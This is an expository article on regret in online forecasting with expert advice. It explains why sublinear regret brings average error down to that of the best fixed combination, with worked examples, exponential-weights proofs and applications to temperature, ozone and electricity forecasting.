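# Regret in online forecasting: why sublinear regret brings average error down to that of the best fixed combination

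## Combining forecasts one round at a time

In each round of online forecasting with expert advice, a forecaster combines several forecasts of the same quantity into one, then learns the true value before the next round. The quantity might be tomorrow's temperature at a weather station, the day's ozone peak or a country's electricity demand. Performance is usually measured by regret, which is the forecaster's total error minus the total error of a fixed strategy, typically the best one in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the forecaster's average error is, in the long run, no higher than that of the fixed strategy. Simple rules can be proved to achieve this without any assumption about how the outcomes are generated.

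### The protocol

In this field, an expert is any source of forecasts, such as a physical model, a person or another algorithm. The forecaster sees only the expert's output. *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2026) combines up to eleven experts for French weather stations. Three are weather models, three are statistically corrected versions of those models, and five are quantiles from a corrected ensemble (many runs of one model, which together give a range of possible temperatures).

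Write N for the number of experts and T for the number of rounds. Round t goes in this order:

1. Each expert i issues a forecast xᵢₜ.
2. The forecaster picks a weight wᵢₜ for each expert and issues the combined forecast ŷₜ = Σᵢ wᵢₜxᵢₜ.
3. The outcome yₜ appears.
4. A loss function ℓ scores everybody. The forecaster's loss is ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ) and expert i's loss is ℓ(xᵢₜ, yₜ). With squared error, the forecaster's loss is (ŷₜ − yₜ)².
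5. The forecaster adjusts the weights for the next round.

The weights in step 2 may depend on the current forecasts and on anything earlier, but not on yₜ. Most of the theory uses convex weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, so the combined forecast lies between the lowest and highest expert forecasts.

The user decides what counts as one series. Pfitzner and colleagues run a separate combiner for every pair of station and lead time, so the 48-hour forecast for Chamonix has its own weights. Mallet, Stoltz and Mauricette (2009), in *Ozone ensemble forecast with machine learning algorithms*, mostly give all monitoring stations the same weights on a given day and add up the squared errors across stations, because they want a combination that still makes sense in places without a station. In other variants, some experts give no forecast in some rounds. In *Forecasting electricity consumption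 by aggregating specialized experts* (2012), for example, an expert may specialise in winter or in public holidays.

### Why the target is relative

A forecaster wants a small total loss, but no method can guarantee one. If the experts' forecasts run from 9° to 13° and the temperature turns out to be 30°, every convex combination is badly wrong.

Dropping the restriction to convex weights does not reduce the worst-case total loss. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, in *How to Use Expert Advice* (1993), describe a person who states a probability p of rain each morning and loses |p − y| that evening, where y is 1 if it rained and 0 if not. Whatever p the person states, one of the two outcomes gives a loss of at least ½. So for any fixed rule, some sequence of wet and dry days gives a total loss of at least T/2 over T days. Saying "50%" every morning always loses exactly T/2, so no fixed rule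 has a lower worst-case total loss.

Regret compares the forecaster with the best expert on the same days. Most sequences look random to both the forecaster and the experts, as long as there aren't too many experts, so the gap between the forecaster's error and the best expert's stays small. The difficult sequences are those with a pattern that one expert has caught, because the forecaster then has to notice quickly which expert is doing well.

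The fixed strategy on the other side of this comparison is the comparator. Let q = (q₁, …, q_N) be a vector of weights that stays the same in all T rounds. The regret against q is

R(q) = Σₜ ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ) − Σₜ ℓ(Σᵢ qᵢxᵢₜ, yₜ),

where both sums run over the same T outcomes. A single expert is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Regret is sublinear if R(q)/T tends to zero, or to something below zero, as T grows.

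This made-up example has two experts and four days of forecasts, scored by squared error. Expert A always forecasts too warm, and expert B usually forecasts too cold. The forecaster starts with equal weights, then weights each expert in inverse proportion to its total absolute error so far. This rule keeps the arithmetic easy but has no performance guarantee.

| Round | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | Weight on A | Combined forecast | A's loss | B's loss | Forecaster's loss | Loss of fixed mix (¼ A, ¾ B) |
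|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 0.25 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 0.375 | 10.5 | 16 | 0 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 0.25 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | | 38 | 6 | 4.25 | 2 |

The forecaster's regret against B, the better expert, is 4.25 − 6 = −1.75. Regret can be negative because the forecaster can mix the experts and change the mix between rounds. Regret against the fixed mix in the last column is 4.25 − 2 = 2.25, or about 0.56 per round. That mix is the best convex combination for these four days, but the forecaster could not have known this before seeing the fourth outcome.

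### Three comparators

"As good as the best fixed strategy" means little unless we specify which strategies are being compared. Mallet and colleagues list the usual choices: the best single expert, the best convex combination, and the best linear combination, whose weights can be any numbers, including negative ones. Each class contains the one before it, so the lowest achievable loss never rises as the class widens.

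In the example, the best expert has a loss of 6, the best convex combination a loss of 2, and the best linear combination a loss of 1. The linear combination puts a weight of −2.125 on A and 4.125 on B, and these weights are hard to trust. If both experts forecast 12° on the fifth day, the combination would forecast 24°.

Why does the mix beat both experts? Because their errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. For squared error and convex weights there is an exact identity, which Pfitzner and colleagues take from earlier work:

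(ŷₜ − yₜ)² = Σᵢ wᵢₜ(xᵢₜ − yₜ)² − Σᵢ wᵢₜ(xᵢₜ − ŷₜ)².

The first term on the right is the weighted average of the experts' losses, and the second is their spread around the combined forecast. In round 1 the average loss is 5 and the spread is 4, so the combined forecast's loss is 1. Disagreement among the experts brings the combined loss below their average loss, but the combination can still do worse than the best expert, because the average may be far above that expert's loss. If A and B both forecast too high a temperature every day, and B were always closer to the truth, the best convex combination would be B alone.

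A linear combination could still improve on B in that case by scaling it down. Mallet and colleagues point out that even with only one model in its pool, a linear rule has a weight to choose, which acts as a correction for the model's bias. Convex weights cannot make this correction. In the temperature study, nearly all of the experts forecast temperatures that were too high at Chamonix during ten days in mid-December, and only the two lowest quantiles stayed near the observations. Pfitzner and colleagues put the quantiles in the pool so that the truth would almost always fall inside the experts' range.

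On recorded data, the gaps between comparators are moderate. Mallet and colleagues used 48 models of ozone over western Europe in 2001 and scored forecasts of daily peaks over 96 days by root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error). The best model had an RMSE of 22.43 µg/m³, the best convex combination 21.45 and the best linear combination 19.24. For the French temperatures, where the comparator may differ for each station and lead time, the best expert had an RMSE of 1.37 °C and the best convex combination 1.23 °C.

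All of these comparators use fixed weights. Mallet and colleagues also computed the error from choosing new linear weights every day using that day's observations, and got 11.99. They call this target certainly impossible to reach, because the weights it needs change erratically from day to day. Sublinear regret against a fixed combination does not guarantee an error close to this target.

### Every sequence, or a typical one

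In classical statistics, the forecaster assumes that the outcomes come from a random process whose properties stay constant over time, estimates those properties from past data, and judges a forecasting rule by its expected loss under that process. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), the standard textbook on the subject, drops that assumption. The outcomes may be random, deterministic, or chosen by an adversary who watches the forecaster and reacts. Expected loss is undefined without a probability model, so the comparator also provides the baseline that the model would have provided.

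A guarantee for individual sequences bounds regret after T rounds for every sequence of outcomes and every set of expert forecasts, not just on average or with high probability. The comparator is the best fixed combination for the given sequence, so it may put more weight on A for one sequence and on B for another. The bound must hold in both cases.

A regret bound that holds for every sequence is useful in practice because forecast data rarely come from a stable random process. For example, weather services modify their models, and a statistical correction trained on the old version may need retraining on the new one. The bound still holds when such a change occurs partway through the sequence.

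A regret bound that must hold against an adversary can be much larger than the regret a forecaster has on ordinary data. Pfitzner and colleagues say the adversarial setting is too pessimistic for temperature, since the atmosphere does not react to forecasts. The standard guarantees also require a loss that is bounded and convex in the forecast. They only limit how much worse the forecaster does than the best fixed combination, so if every fixed combination is poor, a forecaster with tiny regret is poor too.

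### Origins

The idea began in game theory. In a 1957 paper, the statistician James Hannan studied how to play the same game many times against an unknown opponent. His player responds each time to the record of the opponent's past moves, with some smoothing, and in the long run does about as well as if that record had been known from the start. David Blackwell reached a parallel result around the same time through his theory of approachability, which concerns games with vector payoffs. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, write that few people besides Hannan's students knew his findings in detail, perhaps because of his cryptic style and notation, and that computer scientists rediscovered their significance in the 1990s.

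By then computer scientists had their own version. In *Aggregating strategies* (1990), Volodya Vovk constructed a strategy whose total loss is not much larger than that of any strategy in a given pool, whatever the outcomes. In 1991 Thomas Cover brought the approach to investment with his universal portfolio, an algorithm that Vovk later described as merging strategies for trading in securities. Littlestone and Warmuth addressed yes-or-no predictions in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1992; journal version 1994). Every member of the pool starts with weight one, and the algorithm predicts the answer with more total weight behind it. When that prediction is wrong, the algorithm multiplies the weights of the members that were wrong by a fixed number β below one.

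The case β = 0 shows why this can work without any probabilities. Each mistake by the vote then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so if some member of the pool is never wrong, the vote makes at most log₂ N mistakes. When β is above zero, no single mistake eliminates a member. If the best member makes m mistakes, the vote makes at most a constant times (log N + m). Exponential weights, the rule behind many of the later results, extend the same idea to losses of any size.

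### What kind of evidence bears on the claim

Most of the evidence comes from mathematical proofs, which can establish how fast regret may grow on the worst possible sequence and whether any other method could do better. They don't show how good a weather service's best fixed combination is, or how much easier ordinary data are to forecast than the worst case.

Simulations help with the second of these. A researcher who generates the losses can rerun the same set-up thousands of times, increase T as needed and see how the regret grows, but the result holds only for the simulated process.

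Tests on recorded forecasts measure both the comparator's error and the regret. Each test covers a single stretch of history, though, and it is worth checking who picked the settings and when. Mallet and colleagues tuned their settings after the fact on one network of stations, then applied them unchanged to two others. Only a working service can show whether a method holds up in daily use. For several years, Météo-France has used one such combiner for temperature, over a sliding window of 60 days. Determining how much of a service's accuracy comes from the combining requires the individual experts' scores over the same period.

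## How average error splits into approximation error and regret

The proofs all start from the definition of regret, divided by the number of rounds. Write L̂_T for the forecaster's average loss over T rounds and L_T(q) for the average loss of a fixed combination q over the same rounds:

L̂_T = (1/T) Σₜ ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ) and L_T(q) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓ(Σᵢ qᵢxᵢₜ, yₜ).

Regret is the difference between the two totals, so R_T(q) = T·L̂_T − T·L_T(q), where the subscript now shows the horizon. Dividing by T and rearranging gives

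L̂_T = L_T(q) + R_T(q)/T.

The first term on the right is the approximation error, the average loss of the comparator. The second is the sequential estimation error, the average price of not knowing the comparator in advance. In the four-day example above, the forecaster's average loss was 4.25/4 = 1.0625, and it splits differently for each comparator:

| Comparator | Approximation error | Regret per round | Sum |
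|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 9.5 | −8.4375 | 1.0625 |
| Expert B | 1.5 | −0.4375 | 1.0625 |
| Fixed mix (¼ A, ¾ B) | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 1.0625 |

This identity follows from the definition of regret, so it holds even if the losses are non-convex or unbounded and the forecaster is bad. For example, using expert A alone on those four days would have given an average loss of 9.5, which is 0.5 for the fixed mix plus 9 of regret per round. The hard part is finding a rule that can be proven, before anyone sees the outcomes, to keep R_T(q) small.

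### From sublinear regret to a vanishing excess

Suppose a forecaster's regret against every combination in some class C is at most B_T after T rounds, whatever the outcomes. C might be the set of all convex combinations. By the identity, every q in C satisfies

L̂_T − L_T(q) ≤ B_T/T.

The right-hand side is the same for every q, so the inequality also holds for the combination with the lowest average loss over these T rounds. (If no combination attains the lowest value, the infimum takes its place.) Hence

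L̂_T − min L_T(q) ≤ B_T/T,

where the minimum runs over C. If B_T grows more slowly than T, the right-hand side tends to zero, and so

lim sup (L̂_T − min L_T(q)) ≤ 0 as T → ∞.

The statement uses the upper limit, or lim sup, because the difference between the forecaster's average loss and that of the best fixed combination may never converge. It means that for any positive margin, such as 0.01, the forecaster's average loss eventually stays less than that margin above the best fixed combination's, and it may be well below.

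Gaillard's 2015 thesis on forecasting for energy markets, *Contributions à l'agrégation séquentielle robuste d'experts*, gives a stronger version for the best single expert. Its upper limit applies to the worst case over all outcomes and expert forecasts, so the time needed to reach a given margin does not depend on the sequence. If B_T = c√T, the excess is at most 0.01 once T reaches (c/0.01)², and halving that margin takes four times as long.

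A bound that grows in proportion to T would be useless here, and it is also trivial to obtain. If every loss lies between 0 and M, no round can add more than M to the regret, so R_T(q) ≤ MT even for a forecaster who ignores the data. Dividing by T leaves M, which does not shrink. The table shows regret per round for three growth rates:

| Regret after T rounds | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
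|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1T | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| √T | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| ln T | 0.046 | 0.00092 | 0.000014 |

The first two rows are identical after 100 rounds, so a short test cannot distinguish sublinear regret from linear regret. Collecting 10,000 forecasts takes 27 years at one per day, or about 14 months at one per hour, so for daily forecasts the constant in front of √T can matter as much as the rate.

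The split is additive in average squared error but not in RMSE, which forecasting services usually report. If the best combination has an RMSE of 1.23 °C, its average squared error is about 1.51. An average regret of 0.1 raises that to 1.61, which is an RMSE of 1.27 °C. Because RMSE is a square root, the same regret raises it less when the best combination is less accurate.

### Several series that must add up

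An electricity supplier may need forecasts for each region and for the total, and the regional forecasts should sum to the total. Brégère and Huard (2020), in *Online Hierarchical Forecasting for Power Consumption Data*, extend the split to this case, using data from groups of British households. Each series gets one benchmark forecast, and all the benchmarks serve as experts for every series, because consumption in one region is informative about consumption in neighbouring regions. A separate combiner combines the benchmarks for each series. A projection then moves the combined forecasts to the nearest set in which the regional forecasts sum to the total.

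Write S for the number of series and Q for a table of fixed weights with one column per series. If L̃_T is the average squared error over all rounds and series, and R_T(Q) the total regret over all of them, then

L̃_T = L_T(Q) + R_T(Q)/(T·S).

To keep the comparison fair, Brégère and Huard allow only tables of weights whose forecasts add up no matter what the experts forecast. This requirement is one reason all series share the same experts. If each series had its own, every round would impose new equations on the fixed weights, and after enough rounds no weights might satisfy them all.

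Their target is a guarantee of the form

L̃_T ≤ inf { L_T(Q) + E_T(Q) }, with E_T(Q) of order 1/√T,

where the infimum runs over the admissible tables. The estimation error E_T(Q) sits inside the braces because it can depend on Q: large weights usually cost more to learn than small ones. The forecaster does not have to find the Q with the smallest sum. A regret bound that holds for every Q at once also holds for that one.

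Brégère and Huard prove that the total regret is at most the sum of the bounds for the separate combiners, so the projection does not worsen the bound. The true values add up, so they lie on the flat surface of forecasts that add up. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving the forecasts to the nearest point on that surface never takes them further from the true values. Suppose the combined forecasts are 12 for the total and 6 and 5 for its two regions. The projection changes them to 11.67, 6.33 and 5.33. If the true values are 11, 6 and 5, the summed squared error falls from 1 to 0.67, although both regional forecasts get worse. The guarantee covers the average over all series, and the projection can make the forecasts for an individual series less accurate.

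Late data also raise the regret bound. Brégère and Huard forecast every half-hour but assume that readings arrive a day late, so the forecaster no longer sees each outcome before the next round, as the protocol requires. One remedy is to run 48 combiners, one for each half-hour of the day, so that each receives its last outcome before it forecasts again. Each combiner then has only T/48 rounds, so a bound of c√T becomes 48·c√(T/48) = c√(48T), which is about seven times as large but still sublinear. In Brégère and Huard's tests, a single combiner that used day-old weights did much better than the 48.

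### What sublinear regret leaves open

A small forecasting problem shows most of the limits. One expert always forecasts 0 and another always forecasts 1, so a convex combination of them can be any number from 0 to 1. The outcomes also lie in this range. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) analyses this as a guessing game with squared error. Forecasting 0.5 first, and then the mean of all past outcomes, keeps the regret at or below 4 + 4 ln T on every sequence of T outcomes.

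If the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, the best fixed forecast is close to ½ and has an average loss of about ¼ per round. The forecaster's average loss also approaches ¼, because only its excess over the loss of the best fixed forecast vanishes. *Expert Aggregation for Financial Forecasting* (Remlinger, Alasseur and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about mixtures of inaccurate experts.

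If the outcomes instead come in runs, each twice as long as the last (one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on), the best fixed forecast is about 0.33 after 511 rounds, 0.67 after 1,023 and 0.33 again after 2,047. It never settles, and its average loss keeps moving between 0.22 and 0.25. The online forecaster's average loss doesn't converge either, but the gap between the two losses shrinks to zero. Descriptions of the goal often obscure this distinction. *Weighted Last-Step Min-Max Algorithm with Improved Sub-Logarithmic Regret* (2013), for instance, describes the average loss as converging to that of the best linear function.

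A forecaster can do much better than the best fixed combination here. Repeating the previous outcome is wrong only when a run ends, so over 1,023 rounds it loses 9.25 in total, against 227 for the best fixed forecast. Its regret is about −218. A forecaster whose weights change can sometimes beat every fixed combination, so Brégère and Huard go too far in describing the approximation error as "the best prediction error we can hope for". But repeating the previous outcome fails badly when the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, losing 1 in nearly every round, while a constant forecast of ½ loses ¼.

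A forecaster can also have low regret over the whole period but high regret over part of it. Rounds 512 to 1,023 are all 1s. Forecasting 1 throughout that run would have given zero loss, but forecasting the mean of all past outcomes gives a total loss of about 114, or 0.22 per round. The regret over all 1,023 rounds is still small, because no single fixed forecast suits both the 0s and the 1s. Gaillard discusses a stricter measure, adaptive regret, which compares the forecaster with the best expert on every stretch of rounds, when the forecaster doesn't know in advance where the stretch begins or ends.

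The forecaster can do much worse than the comparator in individual rounds. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a regret of √T over T = 10,000 rounds allows 100 rounds in which the forecaster loses 1 and the comparator loses 0, with equal losses in all other rounds. Those 100 rounds could be the coldest days on record. A user who cares most about such days needs a loss function that gives them more weight, or a separate check on how the forecaster does on them.

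The weights need not converge either. If two experts always issue the same forecast, the combined forecast depends only on the sum of their weights, so the forecaster could shift all the weight from one to the other each day without changing any loss. If the experts are merely similar, large shifts in weight between them can still have almost no effect on the error. A weight near zero may therefore mean only that another expert already supplies the same information.

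### When the weights have no limit

So far the bound B_T has applied to the whole class at once. Orabona's definition of "no regret" is weaker, requiring only that R_T(q)/T have an upper limit of at most zero for each fixed q. For convex weights, the two conditions lead to the same conclusion if forecasts and outcomes are bounded. In that case, we can choose a finite list of weight vectors so that every convex combination is close to one on the list. Nearby combinations have nearly the same average loss, so if the excess over each member of the list vanishes, the excess over the entire class also vanishes, up to an error that a finer list makes as small as desired.

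This argument breaks down if the weights can be arbitrarily large, because no finite list of weights is enough. Suppose that the outcome is always 1 and that a single expert forecasts ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on, in stages that are each far longer than the last. The comparators are all fixed multiples of this expert's forecast. A forecaster who always says 0 loses 1 in every round. For any fixed weight, such as 8, the weight times the expert's forecast tends to zero, so that comparator's average loss tends to 1 and the regret against it, divided by T, tends to zero. Yet at the end of each stage, the best weight for that horizon (2, then 4, then 8) has an average loss close to zero if the stage was long enough. The forecaster therefore has sublinear regret against every fixed weight but still loses almost 1 more per round than the best weight at that point.

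Many standard regret bounds for linear combinations depend on the size of the weights. *Uniform regret bounds over R^d for the sequential linear regression problem* (Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2018) starts from a known squared-error bound for a form of ridge regression, a method that penalises large weights. The bound contains the term λ‖q‖², where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty and ‖q‖ is the length of the weight vector q. This term is constant for a fixed q, so dividing it by T brings it towards zero as T grows, but it has no upper limit over all q.

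Gaillard and colleagues then prove bounds that hold for all linear weights at once. Their forecaster drops the λ‖q‖² penalty. If outcomes lie between −Y and Y and there are N experts, its regret is at most N·Y² ln T plus a term that stays bounded as T grows. In the example with the shrinking expert, the bound is at most 1 + ln T, so the excess error per round vanishes. However, the extra term depends on the experts' forecasts and can be very large for some sequences. They remove this dependence only when the forecaster knows all of the experts' forecasts before the first round, and leave open whether it can be removed when the forecasts arrive one round at a time.

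### Choosing the class of comparators

Enlarging the class can only lower the approximation error, but it gives the forecaster more to learn, by an amount that depends on how the class grows. For a bounded convex loss, the usual regret bound against the best of N experts is of order √(T ln N), and Gaillard notes that a bound of the same order holds against the best convex combination. The next section proves these bounds. Going from 10 experts to 11 raises √(ln N) by about 2%, and going from 3 to 133 about doubles it.

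New experts are worth adding if they bring something the pool lacks. Gaillard suggests adding the plain average of all the experts, since it often beats the best of them. This helps when the comparator is the best single expert, but it doesn't reduce the approximation error when the comparator is the best convex combination, because the plain average is already one of those combinations.

To get more variety, Gaillard turned three models of French electricity demand into 133 experts. Some were copies of a model fitted to random resamples of the data. Others corrected the errors of existing experts, focused on particular kinds of weather, or used a different forecast horizon with short-term corrections. The estimation error rose with the number of experts, but the approximation error fell by much more. The combined forecast had an RMSE about 25% lower than that of the best of the 133 experts.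 Gaillard attributes roughly half of the gain to the sequential combining and half to the new experts.

Freer weights can be much more expensive than extra experts. When the forecaster knows the experts' forecasts in advance, the bound of Gaillard and colleagues for arbitrary linear weights is

N·Y² ln(1 + T/N) + N·Y²,

in which N appears as a factor and not inside a square root of a logarithm. Over 365 days, this comes to 0.05Y² per day for 3 experts and 0.85Y² per day for 133. A forecaster who said 0 every day would never lose more than Y², so the second figure promises very little. Nor is this an artefact of a loose proof, at least over long horizons: Gaillard and colleagues also show that no method can improve on N·Y² ln T as the leading term in the worst case.

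Limiting the size of the weights gives a compromise. Gaillard's thesis describes a reduction due to Kivinen and Warmuth for linear combinations whose absolute weights sum to at most β. The reduction replaces each expert's forecast x with two forecasts, βx and −βx, so that every combination within the limit is a convex combination of the new forecasts. It then runs a method for convex weights on the doubled pool. In the four-day example, the best linear combination had weights of −2.125 and 4.125, so β would have to be at least 6.25 to include it. The regret is again of order √(T ln N), but the constant grows with β because the new forecasts are β times as large.

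The comparators could also be more complicated functions of the experts' forecasts than weighted sums, such as all functions of d inputs whose output never changes faster than the inputs do. Gaillard replaces this infinite class with a finite list, chosen so that every function in the class is within ε of one on the list. If the loss does not change faster than the forecast, using the list adds at most εT to the regret over T rounds. Learning which function on the list is best adds about √(T ln M), where M is the length of the list and ln M grows like ε⁻ᵈ. Reducing ε shrinks the first term but increases the second. The best choice, ε ≈ T^(−1/(d+2)), gives a total regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

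That is sublinear for every d, but only barely when d is large. The excess shrinks like T^(−1/3) with one input but only like T^(−1/12) with ten, so with ten inputs it is still about 0.32 after a million rounds, ignoring constants. Gaillard obtains faster rates for squared error with a method that works at several scales, but the rate still gets worse as d grows.

The most flexible comparators can use new weights in every round. *Weighted Last-Step Min-Max Algorithm with Improved Sub-Logarithmic Regret* points out that such a comparator can always match the outcome exactly, so its loss is zero and any forecaster may have linear regret against it. The ozone study's unreachable target was a comparator of this kind, with new weights every day. Sublinear regret becomes possible again if the total change in the comparator's weights over the whole period is limited.

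### Approximation and estimation in ordinary statistics

The terms "approximation error" and "estimation error" come from statistical learning, where a method fits a predictor to a sample and then applies it to new data from the same source. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) splits the predictor's risk, or expected loss on new data, in the usual way. The approximation error is the lowest risk in the class, and the estimation error is whatever the chosen predictor adds to it. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi calls regret the online counterpart of estimation error.

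The statistical split applies to the expected loss of one predictor, fixed after training, on data it has not seen, while the online split applies to the losses that a changing forecaster actually had on one sequence. Regret can be negative, as it was against expert B in the four-day example, but estimation error cannot, because the fitted predictor belongs to the class and so cannot have a lower risk than the best member.

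The comparator also differs between the two splits. In statistics, it is the member of the class with the lowest expected loss. In regret, it is the member that did best on the observed outcomes, partly through luck. For a fair coin, the best possible rule is to always forecast ½. In hindsight, though, always forecasting the observed share of heads would have done slightly better, so the expected regret of forecasting ½ is ¼ for every T. Part of any regret can therefore come from this advantage of hindsight rather than a failure to learn. Here it adds only ¼ divided by T to the average error, which soon becomes negligible.

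Giraud, Roueff and Sanchez-Perez (2015), in *Aggregation of predictors for nonstationary sub-linear processes*, combine the online method with a statistical guarantee. They assume the series comes from a random process whose behaviour may change over time. Outcomes may be unbounded, but the paper limits how strongly each expert reacts to past values and limits the fourth moment of the noise, which rules out overly frequent extreme values. With exponential weights based on the gradient of the squared error, the expected average error is at most the lowest expected average error of any fixed convex combination, plus a constant times √(ln N / T). The comparator is the best combination in expectation, so it does not benefit from hindsight. The excess shrinks at the same rate as in the results for individual sequences.

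Gaillard likens the choice of class to the trade-off between bias and variance, and a larger class does usually mean less bias and more variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* warns that bias and variance are similar to approximation and estimation error but not the same, a distinction Brown and Ali (2024) examine in *Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation*. Bias is how far a fitted predictor's average over many possible training samples lies from the target, and variance is how much the predictor varies around that average. Approximation and estimation error instead use the best member of a class as the reference point. An individual sequence is a single sample with no probability model to generate others, so bias and variance are undefined, but the approximation error and the regret can both be computed once the outcomes are known.

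## Proofs that regret grows no faster than the square root of T

Exponential weights has small regret against the best expert on every sequence, and changing the losses it uses extends this guarantee to the best fixed combination.

### Exponential weights

Write ℓᵢₜ for expert i's loss in round t and Λᵢₜ for its total loss over the first t rounds. The rule has a single setting, the learning rate η > 0, and uses the weights

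wᵢₜ = exp(−ηΛᵢ,ₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp(−ηΛⱼ,ₜ₋₁).

Every expert starts with a total loss of zero, so each starts with weight 1/N. After that, the weights depend only on differences in total loss. If one expert's total is lower than another's by d, its weight is exp(ηd) times as large. The forecaster doesn't need to store the history, because after each round it can multiply each weight by exp(−ηℓᵢₜ) and rescale the weights to sum to one.

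In the four-day example, with η = 0.1, the weight on expert A is 0.5, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.08. It stays the same from the second day to the third because both experts lost 4 on the second day. The forecaster's total loss is 3.56, compared with 6 for expert B and 2 for the best fixed mix.

A learning rate near zero keeps the weights almost equal. A very large one puts nearly all the weight on the expert with the smallest total loss so far. This is essentially the follow-the-leader rule, which does not guarantee sublinear regret.

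### The proof against the best expert

Suppose that the loss is convex in the forecast and always lies between 0 and M. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the proof for M = 1, and rescaling the losses gives the general case. It follows one number, the total weight before rescaling:

Wₜ = Σᵢ exp(−ηΛᵢₜ), with W₀ = N.

The sum of the experts' weights shrinks as the experts make errors. It must shrink a lot if the forecaster's losses are large, but it can't fall below the best expert's weight, which stays fairly large if that expert does well. These two facts limit how far the forecaster's total loss can exceed the best expert's.

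**Step 1: the total weight cannot be too small.** Let Λ* be the total loss of the best expert after T rounds. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so W_T ≥ exp(−ηΛ*), and therefore

ln(W_T/W₀) ≥ −ηΛ* − ln N.

**Step 2: each round shrinks it by a known amount.** From the definition of the weights,

Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁ = Σᵢ wᵢₜ exp(−ηℓᵢₜ).

The right-hand side is an average of exp(−η × loss) over the experts. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality from probability theory, deals with such averages. If a random quantity X lies in an interval of length b, then for any number s,

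ln E[exp(sX)] ≤ s·E[X] + s²b²/8.

Let X be the loss of an expert drawn at random with probabilities wᵢₜ, and let s = −η. The draw is only a way of writing the average, and the outcomes need not be random. With mₜ = Σᵢ wᵢₜℓᵢₜ for the experts' average loss, the lemma gives

ln(Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁) ≤ −ηmₜ + η²M²/8.

The 8 comes from a bound on a variance. As a function of s, ln E[exp(sX)] is zero at s = 0 and has slope E[X] there. Its second derivative is the variance of X under altered probabilities, which is at most b²/4 because X stays within an interval of length b. By Taylor's theorem, ln E[exp(sX)] therefore exceeds sE[X] by at most s²b²/8.

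**Step 3.** Because the loss function is convex, the loss of the averaged forecast is at most the average of the experts' losses, that is, ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ) ≤ mₜ.

**Step 4: add up the rounds.** The logarithms of the ratios add up to ln(W_T/W₀). Combining the three steps gives

−ηΛ* − ln N ≤ −η Σₜ ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ) + η²M²T/8,

and dividing by η and rearranging gives

regret against the best expert ≤ ln(N)/η + ηM²T/8.

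Nothing in the argument restricts how the outcomes or the experts' forecasts arise, so the bound holds for every individual sequence.

Only Step 3 needs convexity, but some such condition is necessary. Suppose the forecaster must say either 0 or 1 and loses 1 when wrong, while one expert always says 0 and another always says 1. For any fixed rule, some sequence of outcomes makes the forecaster wrong in every round. One of the two experts is wrong in at most half the rounds, so the regret is at least T/2. In *The Weak Aggregating Algorithm and Weak Mixability*, Kalnishkan and Vyugin (2007) give a necessary and sufficient condition for sublinear regret when the set of possible outcomes is finite. Each permitted forecast has a list of losses, one for each outcome. The condition is that for any mixture of two such lists, some permitted forecast does at least as well under every outcome. Allowing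 forecasts between 0 and 1, with the distance from the outcome as the loss, satisfies this condition. Another remedy is to follow one expert at random, with the weights as probabilities, and to count the expected loss.

### Where the square root comes from

Raising η shrinks the first term of the bound, ln(N)/η, and enlarges the second, ηM²T/8. The first term accounts for the regret from starting undecided between N experts, and it is large when the weights move slowly. The second accounts for the regret from reacting to losses that may turn out to be misleading, and it is large when the weights move fast.

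For any positive numbers a and b, the sum a/η + bη is smallest when its two terms are equal. This happens at η = √(a/b), where the sum is 2√(ab). Here a = ln N and b = M²T/8, so the best choice is

η = (1/M)·√(8 ln(N)/T),

and the bound becomes

regret against the best expert ≤ M√(T ln(N)/2).

The regret bound has one term proportional to 1/η and another proportional to ηT, where η is the learning rate. Setting η proportional to 1/√T makes both terms grow like √T. If η shrank like T^(−1/3) instead, the terms would grow like T^(1/3) and T^(2/3), so the bound would grow like T^(2/3). If η did not shrink at all, the bound would grow linearly in T.

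Small errors in η raise the bound only slightly. If η is c times its best value, the bound is (c + 1/c)/2 times as large. A learning rate that is double or half the best value therefore raises the bound by 25%, but one that is ten times too high or too low makes it about five times as large.

With ten experts and losses between 0 and 1, the best η for 1,000 rounds is about 0.14. The regret is then at most 33.9, so the forecaster's average loss exceeds the best expert's by at most 0.034. Lowering this bound to 0.01 takes about 11,500 rounds, and halving it to 0.005 takes four times as many. With 133 experts, the excess after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.049.

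The factor M can make the bound too loose to be informative. Pfitzner and colleagues had about 1,250 days of temperature forecasts from eleven experts. If errors can reach 10 °C, squared errors can reach 100 °C², and the bound allows an average excess of 3.1 °C². With a best expert whose RMSE is 1.37 °C, the bound would permit the combined forecast an RMSE of 2.23 °C. This is one reason to look for bounds that do not depend on the largest possible loss in this way.

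### From the best expert to the best combination

The rule above can have linear regret against a fixed combination. If the four days of the example repeat forever, the weight on expert A tends to zero and the forecaster ends up copying expert B. B's average loss is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the best fixed combination, so regret against that combination grows by about 1 per round. Tuning η to the horizon doesn't help, because A's weight still becomes negligible after on the order of √T rounds.

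An expert's own loss does not show whether that expert would improve the mix, so the gradient trick replaces that loss with a number that measures the expert's contribution to the mix.

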